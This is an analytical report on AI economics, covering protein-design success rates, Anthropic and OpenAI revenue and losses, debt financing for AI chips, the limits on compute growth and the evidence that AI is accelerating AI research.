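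| New sequences for a protein that binds MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
| New sequences for a protein that binds VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
| New sequences for a protein that binds PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| New binding loops for antibody fragments, IL-4Rα | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

Redesigning a working protein is clearly easier than inventing one, but it is not always easy. The new sequences for PD-1 differed from the original by a median of only 15%, yet 86% failed. Those for VEGF-A differed by 50% and mostly worked.

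RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had a success rate of 19% in its original 2023 study. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) emphasises the gap between this and OpenAI's lower rate, and suggests that OpenAI shifted attention to a computer benchmark on which it did better. On that benchmark, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded on 43.7% of designs against RFdiffusion's 27.8%, while GPT-6.2 came slightly behind RFdiffusion. OpenAI replies, fairly, that laboratory success rates depend heavily on how strictly a team screens its designs before testing them and on what it counts as binding. The two studies also had only three of their five targets in common, so the comparison is loose. A better comparison would screen shapes from both models in the same way and test them against the same targets.

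GPT-6.2 did very well on some of the 14 kinds of task in the computer tests. It placed small molecules correctly against proteins 93% of the time, compared with 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that some of these scores may reflect memorised answers. The models were weak at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence, the task AlphaFold learned from the archive.

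GPT-6.2 designed working protein shapes without new experiments run for that purpose, which counts against the argument that AI must have new laboratory data to advance in science. But nearly every step relied on old experiments. Its training text included decades of protein research, the target structures came from laboratories, and SolubleMPNN was trained on the Protein Data Bank. The most natural reading is that a general model can now exploit a good archive that other people paid for. Materials science has no comparable archive.

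The result also affects how much new data would be worth in a field that already has plenty. At the list price of about $116 per binding test, each binder found costs roughly $1,070 when 10.9% of designs bind and $610 when 19% do. If a developer could raise its success rate from 10.9% to 19% by spending $1 million on training experiments, it would have to find about 2,200 binders to recover that money. A company with many drug projects might do that, but most laboratories would be better off testing more designs.

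Binding is also the easiest property to test. Onava's results do not show whether the proteins bind only to their targets, stay stable or do anything useful in a cell. OpenAI plans to test next for effects such as killing cancer cells. Public data on those properties are far less complete than data on protein shapes, and the tests cost more. New experiments could therefore help a model learn much more about what a protein does in the body than about how to make it bind.

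## Where the money comes from

Customers pay developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI to use their models. The developers rent most of their computing from cloud companies or from firms that exist only to own chips, and those owners pay for the chips and buildings. Costs come due before the income arrives, so lenders and shareholders cover the difference.

### What customers pay

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, contained the first detailed public accounts of a frontier developer. An amendment a week later added the third quarter, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Revenue from July to September was $17.0 billion, up from $11.6 billion in the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year before. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*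 (2026) reports that most of this revenue came from customers who pay by the token, and a smaller part from subscriptions. About 250 customers had each brought in more than $10 million over the previous twelve months.

Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is still very fast, since a company that grew by 47% every quarter would multiply its revenue by 4.7 in a year.

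Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than long-term capacity, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Excluding donation charges and share-based pay, its profit was 15% of revenue.

OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from leaks. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was reportedly about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). Its reported operating loss for the latest quarter was $13.5 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs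 Growth*).

Two flat months may be only a pause, particularly if customers were reacting to one unpopular model. OpenAI says its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. But investors have already become more cautious. OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target valuation. Anthropic's listing, by contrast, raised $81 billion in November, and by 4 December its shares were 45% above the offer price. Investors seem to be choosing between developers rather than withdrawing from all of them.

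### Compute spending beside revenue

Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic can afford this because its revenue has grown faster, about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. For 2025, it projected $6.8 billion in compute spending and $4.5 billion in revenue, or about $1.50 of compute for every dollar earned. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about 59 cents for every dollar earned.

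OpenAI has made less progress. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending in 2026. That matches its annualised revenue at the end of November, but its revenue for the whole year must be lower, because the annualised figure was only about half that in February. Revenue that doubles in nine months grows 2.5× a year, which is already slower than the growth in OpenAI's compute spending.

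OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at that rate, or less than a year and a half at twice that rate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But it has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments are spread over about two decades, so Anthropic does not need the money now, but it needs its revenue to keep rising.

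### The cloud companies' cash gap

Cloud companies pay for most of the chips and buildings. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine of the largest, five American and four Chinese, will spend $957 billion on long-lived assets in 2026, 106% more than in 2025 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). It expects them to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. These totals include spending on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

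Forecasts beyond 2027 differ widely. Analysts whose estimates were collected by the fund manager Vanguard expect spending by the largest cloud companies to rise from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay almost level until 2030. Such estimates have been too low before. The consensus for AI capital expenditure in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

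For years these companies paid for buildings and equipment out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before such purchases. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that this capital spending was growing by about 70% a year at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, while their operating cash flow was growing by 23%. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

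The table compares Epoch AI's projected dates with each company's free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. The cash figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*.

| Company | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 | When trends pointed to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 |
| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 |
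| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 |

The four total about −$26 billion. Epoch AI's projection also covered Oracle, which had already crossed the line on the same trends. Alphabet and Meta crossed it earlier than projected. According to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), capital expenditure at four large cloud companies rose 108% over the year, while operating cash flow rose only 10.4%.

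A single quarter's figures can be misleading. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and built up an inventory of chips to sell, while Microsoft's figure looks better than it should because suppliers delivered some capacity late. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the four companies had $62 billion left after capital expenditure over twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. The credit-rating agency S&P expects the largest cloud companies to have negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029.

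All of them remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. If a company pays $60 billion for servers that it expects to last six years, it spends the cash immediately but deducts only $10 billion a year from its profit. Their cloud revenue is also growing quickly. In the third quarter, it rose by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Part of this revenue comes from the developers. Anthropic alone has committed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud.

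The cloud companies are covering the gap with borrowing, new shares and leases, according to the financial data company FactSet (2026). The news site The Decoder reports that Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares. Leases are harder to see, because a company that agrees to rent a data centre still under construction doesn't yet record the debt on its balance sheet. The bond investor PIMCO counts $822 billion of these future lease payments, up from $675 billion at the end of February.

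The companies could cut back if they had to, and Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But Meta's shares fell 7% after its results, and Alphabet's fell more than 12%. Phillips concludes that the boom now depends on investors' willingness to fund it.

### How $34.5 billion of debt pays for Anthropic's chips

Anthropic's financial record was too short for it to borrow cheaply on its own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how the company still got more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips that Google develops with the chip company Broadcom.

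Anthropic agreed to lease the chips for five years from AI XPV Platform, a company created for this deal. AI XPV Platform buys racks of chips with money borrowed from investors, led by funds that the investment firm Apollo manages, and uses Anthropic's rent to pay interest and repay the loans. The racks are collateral, so the lenders can have them sold to recover their money if the rent stops. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, which keeps the loans from greatly exceeding the value of the equipment they could claim.

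The $34.5 billion of debt has three classes.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government debt | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The sale money goes first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion. B lenders get only what is left after the A lenders are repaid in full.

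If Anthropic defaulted two years after all the racks arrived, AI XPV Platform would still owe $19.0 billion to the A lenders and $2.9 billion to the B lenders, assuming it had been repaying every class in equal yearly instalments at 6% interest. The racks would by then be worth $17.9 billion, assuming they cost $34.5 billion and lost 28% of their value each year, the rate that Cottier and colleagues used to price training runs. The table also shows a better sale and a worse one.

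| Racks sell for | A lenders receive from the sale | Broadcom pays | B lenders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.0 billion | $19.0 billion | nothing | $2.9 billion |
| $17.9 billion | $17.9 billion | $1.1 billion | nothing |
| $9.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $10.0 billion | nothing |

The B lenders could therefore lose everything they were still owed even if the chips had lost value at an ordinary rate.

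### What the gap between 5.75% and 8.5% shows

Some investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, relying on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips. They asked for 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that difference comes to $660 million a year.

Epoch AI treats the $660 million gap as an upper bound on what the guarantee is worth to investors, because A2 lenders also get repaid first. That priority would be worth something even without Broadcom's guarantee.

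If B lenders wanted only the same average return as A2 lenders and expected to lose everything in a default, an extra 2.75 points would compensate them for a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or about 12% over five years. If they expected to recover half their money, it would compensate them for a risk of about 5% a year, or about 23% over five years. But investors usually also want extra pay for taking risks and for holding debt that is hard to sell, so they probably thought default was less likely than these figures suggest.

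The 8.5% rate on $4.5 billion also doesn't show what investors would charge for the whole sum. Those who took the B debt were presumably the most comfortable with the risk. To raise $34.5 billion without a guarantee, Anthropic would have had to persuade lenders who were more reluctant, and some might have refused at any rate it could afford.

### The case that finance will not bind soon

Epoch AI argued in August that a lack of money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors have since lent nearly all of the $50 billion, much of it before revenue rose sharply.

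The rest of that money, about $15.2 billion, is paying for data centres at five sites. Fluidstack, a company that runs AI data centres, will rent them and lease the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one site, Lake Mariner, the debt carries 7.75% interest despite Google's support, so lenders evidently still see a risk of delays or of gaps in the guarantee.

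Lenders that would finance a company with $9 billion of annualised revenue should be willing to lend more to one with several times that. Each completed deal also gives later lenders a contract to copy and a payment record to study. Broadcom, Apollo and the investment firm Blackstone plan to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of chips by 2028, including some for OpenAI.

So far events have supported the argument. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* reports that banks and Blackstone agreed in October to lend $63 billion for another set of Anthropic's chips. About $43.5 billion is senior debt with Broadcom's support. The other roughly $20 billion is riskier debt, more than four times as much as in the first deal. Anthropic's listing a month later raised another $81 billion, which it does not have to repay.

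### The case that it is fragile

The $63 billion deal nearly fell through when some of the banks considered leaving because they thought the interest was too low for the risk, according to 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, a Chinese account of reports by the Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent a weekend negotiating with them and persuaded them to stay by offering higher rates and better protection against losses. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom will cover any shortfall between what the racks fetch and 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount.

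The banks hope to sell about $21 billion of this debt as bonds, perhaps as early as the first quarter of 2027, and may have to accept a loss if interest rates rise before then. Buyers are already becoming choosy. Morgan Stanley reportedly struggled to sell about $300 million of bonds for a data centre in Kansas City, even after roughly doubling the yield.

The guarantees also concentrate risk at Broadcom. It sells the chips, guarantees much of the debt that pays for them and has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion more, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. That loan could cover about a third of a $125 billion five-year lease. The three commitments total more than $110 billion, close to the $115 billion in AI chip revenue that Broadcom expects in its 2027 financial year. Broadcom is unlikely to owe all of it at once, and it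 may bring in a partner to provide the loan. But Anthropic is also expected to be its largest AI customer in 2027, so if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would lose sales while having to pay lenders.

A supplier's guarantee is weakest in a general slump. If Anthropic failed because a rival had built a better model, the rival might take over its chips. But if it failed because customers everywhere were spending less on AI, the chips would sell for little and Broadcom's other customers would be in trouble too. Moody's, another credit-rating agency, considers Broadcom financially strong but warned that several such deals in quick succession would increase the risk. According to Anthropic's prospectus, a default could also make much of its lease debt due immediately and limit its access to the $42 billion loan.

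Chips may also lose their value before their owners have paid for them. In its accounts, Alphabet generally assumes that servers and networking equipment last six years. They may well keep running that long, but Dubach warns in *AI Capex Arms Race* that the cost of running models is falling so fast that existing chips could become uneconomic sooner.

Falling token prices don't necessarily reduce a chip's revenue. If the price falls to a tenth and better software lets the same chip produce ten times as many tokens, its revenue stays the same, provided customers buy them all. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), use has so far grown faster than costs have fallen, so total spending has gone up. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters, but extra use added far more. The danger is that demand stops growing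 while prices continue to fall, and OpenAI's flat autumn may be an early example.

Dubach also calculates that direct AI revenue covers only about 15% of AI capital expenditure. That calculation uses an outdated revenue figure of $50–100 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together now earn about $118 billion on an annualised basis, but spending has also grown, and $118 billion is about 12% of the $957 billion that the nine cloud companies were expected to spend in 2026. This ratio overstates the shortfall, because chips and buildings generate revenue for several years and cloud companies have many other customers. A better test is how much one data centre has to earn over its life.

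### How much a data centre has to earn

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Suppose the owner spends $25 billion on servers and networking that last five years, and $13 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20. This is close to Alphabet's recent split. The owner borrows the whole sum at 7%, about halfway between the A2 and B rates, and repays each part over the life of what it bought. The equal yearly payment on a loan is

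loan × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*),

where *r* is the interest rate and *n* the number of years. This gives $6.1 billion a year for the servers and $1.2 billion for the buildings. With running costs, the data centre costs $8.2 billion a year.

An AI developer that rents the whole site at cost must earn more than that, because it also has to pay its staff and other expenses. Suppose it keeps 40% of its revenue after paying for compute, as Anthropic roughly did in the third quarter. It then needs

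$8.2 billion ÷ 0.6 ≈ $13.7 billion

of revenue a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly cost of the data centre | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5-year chips, 7% interest, 40% margin | $8.2 billion | $13.7 billion |
| Interest at 5.75% | $7.9 billion | $13.2 billion |
| Interest at 8.5% | $8.6 billion | $14.4 billion |
| Chips last 6 years | $7.4 billion | $12.3 billion |
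| Chips last 3 years | $11.7 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Developer keeps 60% of revenue | $8.2 billion | $20.6 billion |

Chip life affects the revenue needed far more than the interest rate does. Moving from the A2 rate to the B rate raises that revenue by only 9%, while chips that last three years instead of five raise it by 42%. Broadcom's guarantee therefore matters more for persuading people to lend at all than for lowering the cost of computing.

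Falling revenue would have a similar effect to short-lived chips. If prices fell faster than use grew, and the site earned 20% less each year, it would need $19.8 billion in revenue in its first year to cover the same costs over five years. By the fifth year, its revenue would be $8.1 billion.

The example may understate the cost. Anthropic's TPUs cost $34.5 billion for somewhat more than one gigawatt, and the five data centres carry about $10.6 billion of debt per gigawatt. At those prices, the developer would need up to $17 billion a year.

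Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue would support about five gigawatts at $13.7 billion a year per gigawatt. The 20 gigawatts that Broadcom and its partners hope to finance would require another $274 billion in annual revenue. If Anthropic and OpenAI used all of that capacity, their combined revenue would need to grow from $118 billion to about $390 billion, or 3.3 times. That would take about 16 months at 2.5× a year, OpenAI's average pace between February and November, but nearly three years at 1.5× a year. The plan is plausible if growth resumes without a long pause.

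### Who would pay for science

None of these deals depends on scientific discoveries. Lenders count on revenue from all customers, and OpenAI named advertising and cybersecurity as its promising new businesses when it responded to the reports of slowing growth. But the model that writes a company's software can also work on a theorem or design a protein, so science needs its own funding mainly for experiments.

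Drug companies are the most obvious customers. Ginkgo's Jason Kelly put the industry's research spending at $60–80 billion a year. A tenth of that would give AI developers $6–8 billion a year, about half the revenue a gigawatt of computing capacity has to generate. Drug companies could pay more if AI reduced their other research costs, though it does not yet make trials in patients much cheaper.

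A developer could instead take a share of the profits from the drugs it helps to discover. It might then have to wait a decade for the money, and by then it would have replaced its chips at least once. If it spent $10 billion on experiments and received a single payment ten years later, that payment would have to be $23 billion to earn 8.5% a year, or $40 billion to earn the 15% that an investor might want from such a risky project.

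Materials companies seem less likely to pay on that scale. Reading a difficult X-ray pattern with Periodic Labs' Neon costs a little over $4, so even a million patterns a year at that price would bring in only about $4 million. A better superconductor or alloy could be worth much more, but only after manufacturers learn to make it cheaply and customers start using it.

Governments can pay for results that no company could profit from. A business can patent a drug, but it would struggle to charge for a theorem or for the knowledge that 90 recipes failed. The structures that AlphaFold learned from would cost about $14 billion to determine again, or about $300 million for each year it took to collect them. Awards from the US government's Genesis Mission, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, are similar to that yearly figure. A government that kept spending at that rate could eventually build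 another such archive, but building it in five years would cost nearly $3 billion a year.

Finally, developers could pay for experiments with profits from other uses of AI. Google has long used money from advertising and cloud computing to pay for research such as AlphaFold. Anthropic's adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, it would make about $10 billion in a year, which is the cost of cutting experimental error to one eighth in the earlier hypothetical example. Anthropic could also use money from investors. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its listing then added $81 billion. Spending $10 billion would use about 4% of that total.

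AI developers themselves look like the most likely source of money for a large programme, because they can decide quickly and already have the funds. But experiments would have to compete for that money with chips, which bring in revenue within months. Anthropic has also committed to paying for most of its future computing whatever happens, whereas it could cancel a laboratory programme at any time. If revenue growth slowed, experiments would probably be among the first things cut.

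## How long spending can keep growing

A developer can get more computing power by taking a larger share of existing AI chips or by buying from a growing supply. So far the largest developers have done both. But their combined share can't exceed 100%, and once it reaches that limit, their computing power can grow only as fast as the world's supply of AI chips.

### Taking a larger share

At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). By then, manufacturers had sold chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and 12 to 16 million were probably running, since installation takes time. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power, which works out to about 1.7 million H100s. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million and xAI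 600,000 to 700,000. Together, these three had 20–30% of the computing power that was running.

Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but they use much of it to serve cloud customers and to choose which adverts and posts to show users. Epoch AI guesses that their frontier AI teams get roughly half of the two companies' compute, or 15% of the world total, but this guess is the weakest part of the estimate.

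OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's grew about 3× in 2025 and may slow down. If spending rises 70% a year and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, purchases grow by 1.7 × 1.49, or about 2.5×. After *t* years, the developers' share is

starting share × (4 ÷ 2.5)^*t*.

A group that starts at 40% would have 64% after one year and the entire supply shortly before the end of the second year. The table shows how much this result depends on the assumptions. The last row uses the growth rates in Epoch AI's illustration, which covers only OpenAI and Anthropic.

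| Starting share | Developers' growth per year | World growth per year | Years until they use everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4× | 2.5× | 1.9 |
| 40% | 4× | 3× | 3.2 |
| 40% | 3× | 2.5× | 5.0 |
| 20% | 4× | 3× | 5.6 |

Growth would slow before the five developers' combined share reached 100%, because the other users would not give up their chips cheaply. Hourly rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, when Epoch AI published its estimate. For a company that rents, that increase cancels most of a year's improvement in chips. Some of the growth also comes from one developer taking over another's chips. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre, equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second one. That gave Anthropic more computing power but left the combined share unchanged.

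Growth of 2.5× a year would still be fast, but over three years it would multiply computing power by about 16, compared with 64 at 4× a year.

### Spending beside the world economy

To grow faster than that, developers would need the world to spend more on chips and data centres. Total AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output. The next table starts from $1 trillion in 2026 and assumes world output is $120 trillion and grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

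| Growth in spending per year | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7×, the recent rate at the big cloud companies | 1.3% | 2.2% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| 2.7×, enough for 4× more computing each year | 2.1% | 5.5% | 14% | 36% |
| 3.5×, the growth rate of training costs | 2.8% | 9.3% | 31% | 103% |

If total AI spending kept growing 3.5× a year, it would exceed the world's annual economic output by 2030, so it could not sustain that rate. The cost of a single training run could still grow that fast for several years, because a run costs well under 1% of total AI spending and could take a larger share.

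Earlier building booms give a more realistic ceiling on spending. In June 2026, Goldman Sachs economist Ryan Hammond gave three figures for what the largest cloud companies might spend in 2027, according to *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*. The last column of the table applies the 1.49× yearly improvement in chips.

| Basis for the 2027 figure | Capital spending | Growth over 2026 | Growth in computing bought |
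|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' average forecast at the time | $920 billion | 22% | 1.8× |
| AI investment reaches 2–3% of GDP, as in the railway and car booms | $1.1 trillion | 45% | 2.2× |
| All that company cash flow and the safer part of the bond market could fund | $1.4 trillion | 89% | 2.8× |

Even the highest figure is well below 4×. TrendForce's later forecast of more than $1.5 trillion in spending by a wider group of nine companies implies computing growth of at least 2.3×.

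The comparison with railways depends on whether AI spending is measured against the world economy or the American one. A trillion dollars is under 1% of world output but about 3% of American GDP, so if American investors and customers have to bear most of the cost, AI has already reached the scale of the railway boom. A railway network also kept working for decades after a country stopped laying track, whereas AI chips may need replacing after five years, so the industry would have to keep spending heavily just to maintain what it had built.

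In the spring of 2026, Hammond also found little evidence that most businesses were earning more from AI. Only 2% of companies had put a figure on AI's contribution to their profits, and 12.6% of people used AI every day, about 2 percentage points more than a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously since then, but much of it comes from a few very large customers. Keeping spending at railway-boom levels for several years would probably require much wider use of AI.

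Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. Suppose the world's stock of computing power has just tripled in a year, and spending then stays flat while chips keep improving by 1.49× a year. If nobody retired old chips, the stock would double in the following year, then grow about 1.7× and 1.6× in the next two.

### Memory, chips and electricity

Factory output limits how much AI companies can buy. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory. The market research firm IDC estimates that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). Because of the shortage, IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and phone shipments to fall by about 14%. If AI companies took all the remaining memory,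 their supply would double. Growth of 2.5× a year would use up the extra supply in about nine months, unless new designs needed less memory for the same amount of computing.

The factories that make the processors are also full. C.C. Wei, the head of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, said in June 2026 that the company would be unable to meet demand for several years, according to a Wallstreetcn headline.

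Electricity looks like a later constraint for the industry as a whole, although some sites already face delays in getting it. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity each by the end of 2026. OpenAI's plan for 2027 implies growth of about 2.5× a year. If both companies grew at that rate, together they would need about 430 gigawatts by the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the United States.

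A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so a developer whose needs grow 2.5× a year must commit now to sites with about six times its current capacity, long before it knows whether customers will pay for them. Local opposition adds to the risk. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion of projects cancelled over three years. At Epoch AI's price, $85 billion buys only about two gigawatts, so opposition has not yet slowed the industry much.

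Experts emphasize different limits, but their views are compatible. IDC and TSMC say that limited memory and chip production is already holding buyers back. Epoch AI expects the size of the economy to become the main limit within a few years, once the leading developers have used up the available share of it, and has argued that financing is unlikely to stop them before then. Shortages of parts limit growth now, and if factories catch up, the total cost will become the main constraint around the end of the decade.

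### What slower compute growth would do to progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how a compute slowdown would affect what AI can do. They measured ability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency improves when developers run experiments on chips, and the improvement gets harder as the easy ideas run out. After a while, efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, everything on the right-hand side grows with compute:

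growth of Y = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth of compute ≈ 0.89 × growth of compute,

where growth is a continuous rate. The 0.454 measures how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute, and the 0.95 how strongly efficiency responds to experiments. If compute quadruples every year, the time horizon grows by 4^0.89, or about 3.4×, and doubles every 7 months. That matches what METR observed from 2019 to 2025. If compute only doubles every year, the time horizon takes about 14 months to double.

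Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share methods but differ in training compute. The time horizon rose with compute along roughly the same line in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the models with the most compute. Two families of fairly old models are weak evidence for forecasts into the 2030s.

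They then applied the model to OpenAI's projections, in which compute grows at the historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Requiring an 80% success rate would lengthen the delay to seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. If the levelling-off in the test is real, even AI that can do week-long tasks would arrive seven years late instead of two.

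Those dates are already outdated. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about 10× a year, compared with about 3× before 2024, although compute growth did not speed up to match. The paper attributes the faster growth largely to reinforcement learning, which developers could expand quickly from a low base. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, as this training takes up a sizeable part of the budget. The proportional rule may therefore still hold over longer periods, but it did not account for a large change in training methods.

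The forecast also assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better methods, which rules out a surge of progress driven by software alone. An appendix adds human researchers to the model and gives them about two-thirds of the weight. Halving the growth rate of compute then reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because the number of human researchers grows slowly, by about 1.6× a year at OpenAI.

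AI could make research labour grow much faster than that. The table puts other rates into the same formula.

| Compute per year | Research labour per year | Time horizon per year |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 2× | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| 2× | 4× | 2.3× |
| 2× | 7× | 2.7× |

If AI multiplied effective research labour by about seven every year, progress would not slow when compute growth fell from 4× to 2×. This result assumes that labour can replace experiments fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of that elasticity ranged from about zero to 2.58, so the true benefit could be far smaller or somewhat larger.

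### AI that speeds up AI research

The best evidence that AI might make up for slower spending comes from Anthropic. Researchers from METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises their estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. The researchers tentatively attribute 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

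The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4× when they include models from other companies. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That analysis bears directly on whether AI can replace spending.

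Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than twice the labour. If better methods normally supply half of all progress and compute growth stays the same, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two-thirds. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so if labour and experimental compute matter equally, speeding up methods by a factor of 2 to 3 takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner, so the figure may now be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12×.

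Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers become faster will also buy them more chips. In the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice the labour if compute doubles too. An outsider who sees progress double cannot tell which happened without knowing how much the company spent on experiments. After adjusting for growth in research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI caused less than half of the speed-up.

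This objection seems important for cost because AI systems that do research also run on chips. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. At least for now, AI that speeds up research is a reason to buy more computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes "enough compute" a condition for AI that can design its own successor.

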